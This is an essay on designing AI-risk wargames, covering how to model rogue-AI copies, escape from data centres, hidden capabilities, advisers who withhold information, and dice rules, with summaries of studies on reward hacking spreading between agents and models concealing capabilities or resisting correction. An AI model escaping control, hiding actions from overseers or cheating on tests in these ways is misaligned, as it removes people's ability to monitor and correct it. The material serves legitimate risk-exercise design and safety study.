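More copies also explain little of what happens later in the scenario. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, Dean's forecast has the number of copies doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 and their speed rising from 230 to 430 tokens per second, so total output grows 3.7 times. On the curve above, that would make progress less than a third faster. But the forecast has the speed-up in AI research rising from 4 times to 2,000 times, as the models go from superhuman coders to superintelligence. Nearly all of that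 increase comes from better thinking, so a designer who tries to recreate the scenario's ending by adding copies will fall far short or need an absurd number of them.

Returns diminish much less when the work splits into independent parts. If a thousand copies each search a different computer for a password, the return is nearly proportional to the number of copies until they run out of computers.

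### Ten tries at the same lock

For some tasks a single success is enough. An AI that needs one way out of a data centre doesn't care how many of its copies fail to find one. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If ten copies each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. But copies of one model have the same training and can have the same blind spots. If all ten try the same plan, and it either works for all of them or for none, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 20%. The average number of successes is two in both cases, so a designer who looks only at averages will miss the difference.

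Each additional independent try is also another chance for something to go wrong. In the last column of the table, each try has a 10% risk of setting off an alarm.

| Tries | At least one succeeds, if independent | At least one succeeds, if all succeed or fail together | At least one alarm, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% | 65% |
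| 30 | 99.9% | 20% | 96% |

Real attempts usually fall between the two extremes. If the ten tries are equally likely to be independent or to all succeed or fail together, the AI succeeds about 55% of the time.

A facilitator can roll once for each different plan instead of once for each copy. An AI player who wants ten rolls has to describe ten plans that could fail for different reasons. Sending the same email to ten guards deserves more than one roll, because the guards differ, but fewer than ten, because a badly written email would put all of them off. The rule rewards the AI player for having many copies without making success automatic. It also limits the AI to the plans its human player can think of, which may be only three.

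### Whether copies act as one

All these mechanics put one person or team in charge of every copy, which assumes that the copies have the same goals and follow a common plan. Two sets of results from late 2026 give some idea of how far this assumption holds for current models.

In September, Anthropic announced that copies of its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system's layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team gave Claude one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around a certain type of enzyme. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours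 and 949 agent sessions, they recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a discovery that came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats and searched the literature. Copies with the same weights and the same overall brief had ended up doing different things, which led to the discovery. The paper traced the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Any other copy would presumably have had the same signals, so this agent probably found the pattern because of where it happened to look. That supports treating copies as independent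 when they search different places, and as alike when they face the same problem.

The search is weaker evidence about what copies do when nobody gives them a goal. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but that included the brief every agent worked from. The copies divided up a task that people had chosen, which is easier than agreeing on a plan of their own.

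The number of sessions also overstates how many agents worked at once. The agents used 215.6 million tokens, or about 2,800 per second over the whole run. About 60 copies could match that rate at the slowest speed in Dean's forecast. Giving the AI player 949 simultaneous actions, based on the headline figure, would treat sessions that ran at different times as if they had all run at once.

The second set of results concerns whether copies behave alike. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could honestly report the fault or submit code that failed, or they could cheat by writing code rigged to pass, which their instructions forbade.

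Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. The weights were the same throughout, so agents that began as identical copies acted differently because of what they had read. But the effect depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

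Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the recent work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated grew from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after three rounds.

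Even in the networks without warnings, most agents followed the rule, so an AI player who orders every copy to rebel at once has more control than these agents had over one another. A game could instead start with one group of copies breaking the rules and let the behaviour spread each round to groups that share work with it. The experiments do not justify using 44% as the chance of spreading, because all the tasks were programming problems and copying a cheat is very different from joining a conspiracy. They do suggest actions that the human players should be able to try.

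Catching one copy cheating may not deter the others, because exposing a trick also shows them how it works. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat themselves.

Starting afresh worked better. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. The habit seems to have depended mostly on what was in the agent's working memory, so human players who suspect a group of copies could wipe its memory and restart it, though they would lose any work in progress. This would not help against an AI whose bad goals came from its training, since every restarted copy would have them too.

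### Growth between rounds

An AI player's budget can change a great deal during a game that covers a year or more. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes that the AI's power snowball through a series of tiers until, around "Tier 6", it is almost unstoppable unless the whole world drops everything to fight it. It also gives AI research diminishing returns, which would slow the snowballing. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the resources needed for each tier increase.

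Suppose each tier doubles the AI's research speed and the first takes 12 weeks to reach. If each tier needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine weeks and the third just under seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 weeks and the third takes 27.

| Tier | Week reached, if each tier needs 1.5 times as much research | Week reached, if each needs 3 times as much |
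|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 30 |
| 3 | 28 | 57 |
| 4 | 33 | 98 |
| 5 | 37 | 158 |
| 6 | 39 | 249 |

Research has diminishing returns in both versions, but the AI reaches Tier 6 in nine months in one and nearly five years in the other. If each tier needed exactly twice as much research as the one before, every tier would take 12 weeks. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI research, so the designer's choice of ratio largely determines whether the game ends in a takeover. In the fast version, the AI gains three tiers during the third three-month round, so the human players would see it at Tier 2 on one turn and at Tier 5 on the next. Shorter rounds late in the game would give them a chance to respond.

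Compute grows more steadily than research speed. Dean forecast that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading lab's by a factor of 3.4. The fourth root of each figure gives the growth factor for a three-month round, about 1.22 for the world and 1.36 for the lab. A lab that starts with 100 of the world's 500 units would have 136, 184, 250 and 340 units after four successive rounds. The world's total would reach 1,125, and the lab's share would rise from 20% to 30%. Doubling the AI's compute every round would multiply it by 16 in a year, nearly five times the factor Dean forecast for the leading lab.

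Compute budgets can also collapse. In the AI Futures game with the competing factions, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, then mattered even more, because a month of its production was now larger relative to the compute that remained.

In Dean's figures for the end of 2027, the world has the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. It made 60 million of those that year, or five million a month, so a month's production is 5% of the total. If strikes destroy 80% of the chips, a month's production becomes 25% of what remains, and four months of undisturbed production would double the surviving compute. Whoever controls the chip factories can then decide who recovers first, so the game needs to track the production of new chips as well as the number in use.

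The strikes can also improve the AI's position. A rogue AI hidden on one million chips would start with 1% of the world's compute. If the missiles missed it, its share would rise to 5%, and its opponents would have lost most of the copies they could have used to look for it.

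## Information: what the AI player sees and what it can hide

A rogue AI hiding on rented servers needs to know where its opponents are searching and to keep them from learning where it is. Seeing more than the other players and hiding more from them are separate advantages, though game designers often cover both with one rule that gives the AI player "private information". Human players can stop an AI from reading the President's messages by meeting in person, but they would have to test it to discover that it has secretly learned to break into data centres.

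### Current reports and old ones

Breaking Defense describes an Army War College proposal for giving one side a better view. It needs only an umpire and two rooms. The umpire keeps the true map. Each turn, the umpire tells the side with the AI where the pieces are now, and tells the other side where they were one or two turns ago. Both sides choose their moves, and the umpire updates the true map and keeps the old one to show later. The delay represents the time human analysts need to review drone footage that an AI could process almost at once.

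On a map of hexagons, a unit that can move one space per turn could be in any of 7 spaces one turn after a sighting, and in any of 19 after two turns. The general formula is

possible spaces = 3*r*² + 3*r* + 1

where *r* is the age of the report in turns multiplied by the unit's speed in spaces per turn. A unit that moves two spaces per turn could be in 61 places by the time a two-turn-old report arrives. A data centre stays where it is, so an old report of its location is as good as a new one.

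Most AI exercises have no map, but the facilitator can keep a log of events and show the human players last round's version. When rounds last months, the human players should learn of events like a missile strike at once, and the delay should apply only to information that takes work to interpret, such as whether a rival's purchases mean it is training a new model.

Human analysts also never get to some of their material, and delaying the human side's information doesn't represent that. A hundred drones filming around the clock produce 2,400 hours of video a day. If 100 analysts each watch eight hours of it, they get through a third. Instead of imposing a delay, an umpire could let the human side choose a third of the map to get current information on, while the AI side gets current information on all of it.

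### Listening in

If players send written messages through the facilitator, the facilitator can copy some of them to the AI player, such as those sent over a network the AI has broken into. Breaking Defense adds two options for games played on computers: cutting off messages to simulate jamming, and sending false ones to simulate hacking. Besides being misled by a false message, players who discover it may also stop trusting real ones.

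Ten human players can form 45 pairs, and the AI player can't follow 45 conversations in half an hour, although a real AI could search them all. The facilitator could let the AI player ask one question per round, such as "Is anyone planning to shut me down?", and answer it by checking the human players' messages. The human players should also have a slower way to talk that the AI player can't monitor, such as a meeting in the corridor that uses up half their negotiating time.

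### Everyone's adviser

In the AI Futures games, every important player has an AI adviser once AI passes a certain level of capability. The AI player then hears plans directly from the people making them, so it may not need to intercept anything. In *AI #92* (2024), Mowshowitz describes playing OpenAI's chief executive in a wargame by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz concluded that everyone would delegate to the AIs, which would only have to appear helpful and aligned. Anyone who refused would expect to lose to those who delegated, unless everyone could agree to refuse.

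In *AI 2027*, the leading company gradually comes to trust Agent-3. It starts asking the model how to allocate resources and handle relations with the government, and grows less sceptical as the model builds a good record on short-term decisions.

A game has to make the AI's advice useful as well as dangerous, or cautious players will decline it. For example, a President who consults the AI could get this round's intelligence instead of last round's, while the AI player reads the President's orders in advance. The AI player also chooses what to pass on, so it could warn the President about Chinese troop movements and leave out an offer of talks from the same report. In one AI Futures game, the AIs used every conflict between the humans to advance their own goals.

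A player who controls the AI advisers to both Washington and Beijing can pool their secrets, even if the two AIs might have no way to communicate. In *AI 2027*, for example, China runs a version of the stolen Agent-2 on its own computers while the American company uses Agent-3. The facilitator could require the AI player to open a channel between the two advisers before pooling their secrets, and give security staff a chance to notice it.

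### Extra data in place of better reasoning

A real AI may have the same data as its opponents but infer more from it. Suppose an AI works out from public electricity records and job advertisements that a government is building a secret data centre, while human analysts read the same records and miss it. The facilitator can simulate this most easily by telling the AI player about the data centre. But human players who learn that their secret is out will look for a spy or a stolen file. In the scenario, tighter security would not help, because the AI used only public information.

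The facilitator can avoid some of this by giving the AI player only conclusions that follow from data the AI has, and noting where each came from. A conversation in a room without microphones would then stay private until someone acted on it. The facilitator still has to make the inferences, so the AI can't notice anything that the facilitator hasn't.

Giving the AI player a pile of raw reports is unlikely to work better. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) found in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that a growing number of research options could overwhelm players. Some chose at random, some quickly settled for a "good enough" target, and others aimed for one particular long-term technology. An AI player could well respond to forty pages of intelligence in the same ways.

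### Secret actions and private goals

A player can hide an action by submitting it to the facilitator in writing. Avin and colleagues describe an early version of Intelligence Rising in which players negotiate, then choose private and public actions. The facilitator decides the results and reports them either to the team concerned or to everyone, in a "world update" at the start of the next turn. Players can also keep research private, and one question the game explores is how they respond when they suspect a rival of secretly working on advanced AI.

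Players need to understand the secrecy rules before they rely on them. In one game of Intelligence Rising, the person playing Alphabet, Google's parent company, wanted to hide a push for human-level AI that broke an international agreement. The player didn't understand how secret actions worked and assigned researchers to the project openly, and China attacked the company's headquarters. The facilitator later thought that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the work secret and that dice should have decided whether it did, but the question came up only after the player had assigned the researchers.

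Everyone in that game can act secretly, so secrecy alone would give an AI player no advantage. A designer who wants the AI to hide its actions better than people do could give it a lower chance of discovery. Suppose the other players have a 50% chance of noticing each secret action by a human team and a 10% chance of noticing each one by the AI. Over four actions, they will catch the human team at least once 94% of the time and the AI 34% of the time.

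Goals can also be secret. In a game for a retreat held by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, each team sees a hidden win condition on its own device, and everyone learns the others' conditions at the end. In the AI Futures exercise, where dice determine the AI's goals, the other players may have to infer them from what the AI does, and can easily get them wrong. In one run, the Western AI was aligned, but whenever the Western players tried to draw out its abilities, it said it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and concluded it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that they had been aiming for a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

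### Hidden capability and the clues it leaves

*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes that the AI's actual capabilities should probably be private. Players may then know that an AI is hostile but not whether it can escape from its data centre. The AI player and the facilitator could share a card listing what the AI can do this round, while everyone else sees only what its developer has announced.

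The facilitator then needs two records. The secret one lists each hidden event, who knows about it, what traces it left and when someone could find them. The public one lists what everybody has heard. In Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame*, an adaptation of the *AI 2027* exercise for leaders of the animal movement, the organisers displayed notes on actions and outcomes during play. If capability is hidden, such notes should report what people in the game's world believe. For example, they should say "The company's tests found no dangerous abilities" rather than "The AI has no dangerous abilities", because the first statement will still be true after the secret comes out. One of Avin and colleagues' games ended with sources telling the New York Times that someone had developed human-level AI, and the sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

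Before keeping an event secret, a facilitator should ask who could see its effects, because some events are too big to hide. In Red Horizon 2018, a crisis exercise for senior leaders, the American team faced an AI emergency that ended when a participant manually deactivated every US nuclear weapon with about five seconds to spare. According to the Davis Center's *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon*, the teams playing China, Russia and NATO did not learn of this until the final debrief. Real rivals would probably notice the United States deactivating its whole nuclear arsenal, and their reaction would be part of the crisis.

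Different players should get different clues. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself outside the company, and the President later sees an early version of Agent-3. Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing, because the company had promised to share models before deployment but counted only external deployment. A game could give the safety team a test result, the President a briefing and the press a rumour. The megagame proposal includes a media player who interviews the others and writes regular news briefs, so information can also spread without the facilitator.

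Clues about the AI player's intentions should be ambiguous, as real ones are. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current AIs try to look as if they performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. The author doesn't think this reflects a coherent hidden goal or intentional sabotage. So if players learn that the AI has exaggerated its results, they could be seeing a common flaw or the start of a takeover.

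The facilitator can use simple arithmetic to decide how strong a clue should be. Suppose the players think the AI has a 25% chance of being dangerous, and they have a test that flags 60% of dangerous AIs and 20% of safe ones. In 100 games, the test would flag 15 of the 25 dangerous AIs and 15 of the 75 safe ones. A flag therefore raises the chance of danger to 50%, and a second flag from an equally good, independent test raises it to 75%. If the first test doesn't flag the AI, the chance falls from 25% only to about 14%. The facilitator has to allow false alarms, or the players will learn to treat every clue as proof.

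### The same round, open and hidden

In a hypothetical round representing three months, the AI player has just become able to break out of its developer's network and run on outside servers, and it wants to do so. Nobody else knows its goals.

In the open version, everyone learns from a card on the table that the AI can escape. In the hidden version, they learn from the public card only that the AI writes better software than the company's staff and has passed its safety tests. The safety lead also gets a private note about unexplained traffic leaving the network at night.

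| Player | Likely choice if capability is open | Likely choice if capability is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | Cuts the AI's outside connections and delays its release | Releases a cheaper version to stay ahead of rivals |
| Safety lead | Spends the round guarding against an escape | Chooses between investigating the traffic and finishing routine tests |
| US President | Prepares an emergency shutdown and calls Beijing | Tightens controls on chip exports |
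| China's leader | Weighs a joint pause against stealing the model | Keeps building data centres |
| AI player | Waits, or bargains openly | Copies itself to outside servers |

Evidence from play suggests that an open card would help the humans cooperate but might not stop the race. Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily when they recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. But in almost all their games, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved risky. These were early patterns from a small number of games.

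In the hidden version, much depends on whether the safety lead can get anyone to listen. Mowshowitz's team tried to raise its alignment concerns with the President, but the player in that role was distracted by geopolitics and didn't respond. A clue that reaches one busy person may have no effect, which is realistic, but a facilitator who wants to test how governments respond to a warning has to make sure they receive one.

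### How much a real AI could hide

Developers can inspect and test their systems, so a game that lets the AI player hide everything overstates what an AI could conceal. In *AI 2027*, weaker AIs monitor Agent-3's output, and researchers train detectors called probes to pick up signs of bad behaviour. The researchers also set up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, although by then the AIs are smart enough to guess that some are fake.

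Musheno reports in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that real models have concealed their capabilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction in staged tests, but cautions that this is not evidence that released models are malicious. The results show that testers can catch a model hiding something, but they don't show how often testers miss one. In one AI Futures game, the American labs missed an AI's drive for power because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which that AI would have avoided anyway.

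Letting the AI player hide everything would also rule out an ending that the exercise's own designers wrote. The AI Futures Project notes in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* that the company in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* learns that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. A game can allow this by making inspection an action, so that failing to check for power-seeking is the players' own mistake. To inspect, a player gives up something else and names what to look for, and the facilitator answers with some chance of error.

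The megagame designer would reply that surprise is the point, which is why the proposal treats private capability as a key part of the design. That is a good reason to keep the AI's abilities off a public card, but not to hide every trace of them. Players who miss or misread clues can still be surprised, and they can learn from the mistake. Avin and colleagues hold a debrief straight after play, in which participants learn the hidden state of the world and discuss what surprised them. Using the facilitator's secret record, the players could go back to the round when the safety lead saw the night-time traffic and work out why nobody followed it up.

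## Dice: rolling for what the AI can do

A hidden card may list breaking into data centres among the AI's abilities, but the facilitator still has to decide whether a particular break-in works. A capability roll uses dice to decide. The roll can also represent an AI that thinks better than its player. The player can announce that the AI is trying to persuade a minister to delay an inspection, without composing the argument, and the rules can give the AI better odds than a human lobbyist would have.

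The simplest version uses one twenty-sided die and a target number, the lowest result that succeeds. With a target of 11, ten of the twenty faces succeed, so the chance is 50%. A modifier is a number that the player adds to the roll. An AI with +3 for hacking needs only an 8 and succeeds 65% of the time. As long as the answer falls between 0 and 1, the formula is

chance of success = (21 + modifier − target) / 20

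In an opposed roll, the AI player and the player defending the network each roll a die and add their modifiers, and the higher total wins. A modifier matters less than it does against a fixed target, because the defender's roll also varies. An AI with +10 always succeeds against a fixed target of 11, but it wins about 88% of opposed rolls against a defender with no modifier, if the players reroll ties. Opposed rolls suit scenes where a security team is hunting the AI, while a server that nobody is watching can have a fixed target.

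A reroll lets a player who has failed try again. It raises a 50% chance of success to 75%, as a +5 on a d20 would, but it raises a 10% chance only to 19% and a 90% chance only to 99%, about as much as a +2. Rerolling also means assuming that the first failure was bad luck. If the minister has no authority over the inspection, a second attempt should fail too, just as ten copies of an AI with the same bad plan would all fail.

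### What a +1 is worth

On a twenty-sided die, a +1 adds five percentage points to the chance of success, unless success is already certain or is impossible even with the bonus. On two six-sided dice, the effect depends on the total needed, because middle totals come up more often than extreme ones. Six of the 36 combinations make 7, and only one makes 12.

| Needed on two six-sided dice | Chance | With +1 | Similar chance on a twenty-sided die | With +1 |
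|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| 7 | 58% | 72% | 60% | 65% |
| 9 | 28% | 42% | 30% | 35% |
| 11 | 8% | 17% | 10% | 15% |

The difference is easier to see in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A 75% chance, for example, is odds of three to one. On two six-sided dice, a +1 roughly doubles the odds whenever the player needs anything from 5 to 11. On a twenty-sided die, it raises the odds by about a fifth from a 50% chance but more than doubles them from a 5% chance. Large modifiers on a twenty-sided die therefore give the largest proportional boost to unlikely rolls. A +5 turns a 5% chance into 30%, so a sensible AI player will start attempting things that should be nearly hopeless.

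Large modifiers also make the player's ideas matter less. A facilitator might add 2 for a clever plan and subtract 2 for a careless one, a swing of 20 percentage points. But if the AI already has +10 against a target of 11, a clever plan adds nothing, so the player has little reason to think of one.

### The 95% ceiling

In many role-playing games, a 1 on a twenty-sided die always fails, so no modifier can raise the chance of success above 95%. A contest in which people have measured the gap between machines and humans can help us judge whether that limit is too low for a superhuman AI.

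Chess players use the Elo system, which turns a difference in ratings, *d*, into the score the stronger player should expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The Elo formula counts a win as one point and a draw as half, and an expected score of 95% corresponds to a gap of about 510 rating points. On a twenty-sided die, a +1 is worth about 35 Elo points near an even contest, but about 130 when it raises the expected score from 90% to 95%.

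The rating gap between the top chess program and the top human is far larger than 510 points. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen leads the human list in December with 2804. CCRL (2026), which tests chess programs against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 highest in fast games in May, at 3792. A gap of 988 points gives the program an expected score of 99.7%. Carlsen would score about one point in 300 games, compared with one in 20 for an opponent facing a 95% ceiling.

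The two lists use different scales, since one is based on games between people and the other on games between programs on particular hardware. Ratings also depend on the type of chess. Stockfish 18 is rated 4103 on a CCRL (2026) list for Fischer Random, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, advises readers to check other rating lists too. Even if the fast-game figure were 400 points too high for a comparison with humans, the program's expected score would still be about 97%.

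Percentile dice, which produce a number from 1 to 100, don't quite reach the chess gap either. An AI that fails only on a 1 succeeds 99% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 800 Elo points. A simple fix on a twenty-sided die is to roll again after a 1 and count the attempt as a failure only if the second roll is also a 1. That happens once in 400 attempts, equivalent to a gap of about 1,040 points.

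Few actions in an AI exercise resemble chess, where both players can see the whole board and no piece ever breaks down. An AI that breaks into a laboratory may find that a technician has switched the server off for repairs, which it could not have predicted however intelligent it was. A ceiling of 95%, or even 80%, on the chance of success is reasonable when the outcome depends on hidden facts like this. But when the AI already has all the information it needs, as when it looks for an error in a published proof, the ceiling makes a very capable AI look less capable than it is.

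### One roll or five

Suppose the AI tries to sabotage a chip factory. One facilitator treats this as a single action with a 90% chance of success. Another splits it into five steps: finding a flaw in the factory's network, getting in, learning how the machines work, changing their settings and hiding the change. If each step needs its own roll at 90% and any failure ruins the plan, the AI's chance of success falls to 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

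The AI is equally capable in both versions, and only the number of rolls has changed. For the whole plan to keep a 90% chance of success, each of the five steps would need a chance of about 98%. A twenty-sided die on which a 1 always fails allows at most 95% per step, so the plan would work at most 77% of the time.

This gives the AI player a reason to be vague, since every detail can lead to another roll. That is a bad incentive in an exercise meant to reveal how an AI might attack a chip factory. The facilitator can avoid it by setting the number of rolls for each kind of goal before hearing the plan. Alternatively, the facilitator can use a single roll for the whole plan and let the size of a failure determine how far the AI got. Missing the target by one might mean that an engineer notices the changed settings, while missing it by ten might mean that the AI never got into the network.

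The odds also depend on whether the AI can retry a failed step. If it can quietly retry each one once, a 90% step becomes a 99% step, and the five-step plan works 95% of the time. The facilitator can therefore ask whether a failed attempt at each step would raise an alarm. An AI searching a stolen copy of the factory's software can fail repeatedly for a week without anyone noticing, but one guessing a password on the live system may get only one try.

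The same arithmetic applies over a whole game. An AI that makes 20 secret moves, each with a 95% chance of staying hidden, has only a 36% chance of keeping them all hidden. A designer who thinks a superhuman AI would rarely slip needs fewer rolls or a higher maximum chance of success.

### Resources, dice and judgement in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, in which players act for governments and AI companies, combines dice with resources. In the early version that Avin and colleagues describe, each organisation has a limited amount of AI "talent" to divide among research projects every turn, and it rolls one die for each unit it puts into a project. Players can attract talent or take it from rivals, so political moves can change an organisation's chances of succeeding at research. In the game where China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the company had only one unit of talent left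 for its attempt at human-level AI, and the roll failed.

The player slides *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* give the basic rules of a later version. In each round of about 30 minutes, a team takes two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its talent. Teams have hard power for military action, soft power for shaping opinion and laws, cyber power for hacking and defence, and a budget. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice to resolve actions, and a 5 or 6 is a success.

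If a facilitator gives a team one die for each point it spends and requires one success, the team succeeds 33% of the time with one die, 56% with two, 70% with three and 91% with six. The second die adds 22 percentage points and the sixth adds about four. The chance never reaches 100%, so a pool of dice needs no special rule about 1s. The facilitator can make an action harder by requiring two successes, which three dice produce only 26% of the time and six dice 65%.

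A team wins if one of its powers is three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone develops such a technology without enough safety measures.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that, even with dice, the game needed significant on-the-spot judgement from facilitators. For example, facilitators differed slightly in how they resolved the nationalisation of a company or decided how safe an advanced AI was. In one game, the US team offered to submit to Chinese rule to stop a race. The facilitator gave this a very low chance because the country had a populist president, and the roll failed. The US team then backed Alphabet's attempt to build human-level AI first. The facilitator's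 view of American politics had made failure likely before the roll, although a roll like that can feel neutral to the players.

Some of the game's dice rolls represent historical luck rather than anyone's ability. In the journal version of the paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe a US election every two turns, or four years. The facilitator takes into account unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy, and then a roll decides the result. Running the game gave them respect for how much arbitrary factors can matter, and they compare the dice to Cold War incidents in which one person's decision probably prevented a nuclear war. A designer who adapts these rules for an AI player should keep rolls for luck separate from rolls for ability. Better thinking would raise an AI's chance of breaking a code, but not its chance of getting the result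 it wants in an election it has done nothing to influence.

### Rolling for what the AI wants

In the AI Futures exercise, the AI player first rolls dice to set the AI's starting values. The values can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that his character's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* instead of depending on this roll.

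Chance is a good way to set the AI's goals because the other players can't infer them from the designers' known opinions, and the person playing the AI doesn't have to choose between being a villain and a helper.

The spread of possible goals is still an assumption, and a group that plays only a few times may see little of it. If half the outcomes were misaligned, a group that played twice would have a one in four chance of never meeting a misaligned AI. Organisers who want to test a particular safeguard could choose the goals themselves and tell only the AI player.

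A roll at the start also gives the human players no way to improve the odds. In Intelligence Rising, safety research can affect whether an advanced AI turns out to be safe. In one game, China spent years checking its safety procedures before deploying its system, and a ten-sided die then came up in its favour. An AI Futures game could copy this by rolling again whenever a company trains a new model, with a modifier for the company's safety work. Researchers disagree about how much that work should help, so the modifier would be another assumption that players ought to know about.

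### RAND's robot vehicles

When an AI's advantage is narrower than general intelligence, designers can represent it by changing a game's rules and statistics. In a military experiment at RAND, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame and the statistics used to work out the results of combat. These changes added remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and vehicles whose AI gave them a better picture of their surroundings. A US force then fought a Russian one at the level of a company, a unit of roughly a hundred soldiers.

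The journal version, by Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), explains that the researchers based the new rules and figures partly on the US Army's developing plans for robotic and AI-enabled systems. They went beyond those plans by letting some vehicles find, identify and attack targets without human intervention. They also added weaknesses, such as vulnerability to jamming.

Participants played a baseline game and an AI game. According to *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are...* (Keller, 2021), the US side had remotely controlled vehicles in one scenario and fully autonomous ones in the other, which was set in the 2030s. The Russian side had conventional vehicles in both. The remotely controlled vehicles had clear weaknesses that an opponent could easily exploit. For instance, destroying the crewed vehicles that controlled them effectively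 disabled them too. Players used robotic vehicles as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. Limited reconnaissance and artillery allowed the Russian side to stay in place.

Some of these results follow almost directly from the rules. If a vehicle needs a human controller, killing the controller will stop it. The use of robots as bait is more informative, because players chose to do it once they had expendable machines. But two games are too few to separate the effect of the new figures from the players' decisions and luck.

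The method suits AI exercises when a designer can break an ability into parts that someone has measured or planned, such as a sensor's range or a weapon's hit rate. It left strategy to the human players. A designer who wants to represent a brilliant AI general would have nothing like the Army's plans to start from.

### Setting a persuasion roll

Persuasion is a good test of whether measurements can set a capability roll, because it often matters in these games and researchers have compared AI with skilled humans at it. *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame* (Paul, Connable and colleagues, 2021) already sets out formal rules for contests over influence, in a rulebook with a formal adjudication process that was written for the US Marine Corps and that two teams used in training.

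In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and humans try to change people's minds about British policy issues through written conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

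The study also counted how many people who initially opposed a policy ended up supporting it. A facilitator can convert these figures directly into target numbers for whether a minister says yes, which can't be determined from an average shift.

| Persuader | Opponents who changed sides | Nearest target on a twenty-sided die |
|---|---|---|
| Least successful group of humans | 24% | 16 |
| Most successful group of humans | 34% | 14 |
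| AI | 48% | 11 |

The AI's modifier is therefore about +3 over the best group and +5 over the weakest, but a +3 is too large for harder targets. If a minister would agree with a skilled human only 5% of the time, a +3 raises the chance to 20%. In the study, the AI's odds were about 1.8 times those of the best human group, and the same ratio would give it a chance of less than 9% with the minister. Two six-sided dice work better because a +1 on them roughly doubles the odds across most of the range, which approximately matches the AI's measured advantage over the best humans.

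The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The AI therefore deserves its bonus in text-based play with a willing reader, but it may deserve none if it has to keep its messages short. Because the bonus mostly represents speed, a game that gives the AI extra persuasive messages each round for writing fast, and then adds a modifier to every message, counts the same advantage twice.

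The size of the modifier also depends on the request. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. But the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI. For a yes-or-no request, that is a +1 on a twenty-sided die. Most of the difference was in how much donors gave, so the game could have the AI raise a larger sum on a successful roll instead of giving it a better chance of success.

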